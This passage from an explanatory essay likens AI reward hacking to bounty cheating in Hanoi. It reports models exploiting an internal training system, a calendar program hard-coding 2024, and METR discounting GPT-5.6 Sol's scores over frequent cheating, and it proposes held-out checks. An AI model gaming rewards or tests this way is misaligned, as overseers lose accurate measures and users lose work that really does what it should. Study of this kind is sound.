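In both settings, closing one loophole also tends to leave others. If Hanoi had demanded whole carcasses, it could still have ended up paying for farmed rats. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) observes that each fix to an AI system's reward tends to lead to new gaming of something the designers were not checking, much as financial firms find ways around each new regulation. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had found its models exploiting an internal software system,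 patched the faults and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to use it.

The analogy may understate the danger in one respect. Hanoi's hunters each decided separately whether to cheat, and every honest one did some good. Copies of an AI model all share the same training, so a bad habit in one is likely to be in all of them.

Remedies carry over less well to AI training when they depend on a person's fear of loss. A Louisiana hunter who risks losing a registration card has a reason to be honest even when nobody is watching. A penalty in training is only part of the score, and it discourages whatever the grader detects. Alibaba's Qwen team found that penalising particular patterns of hacking reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

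Measuring the intended result separately is the remedy that applies best to AI training, because it does not depend on why the score went wrong. For the calendar program, designers could check a few hundred other months, including February 2028 and February 2100, and leave those results out of the training score. The line about 2024 would fail this check immediately. METR took a similar precaution when it declined to treat the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a robust measure of the model's abilities. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. Separate checks also need protecting, because if designers keep retraining a model until it passes the extra months, those months become another target that can be met without the intended result, as the rat tails were in Hanoi.
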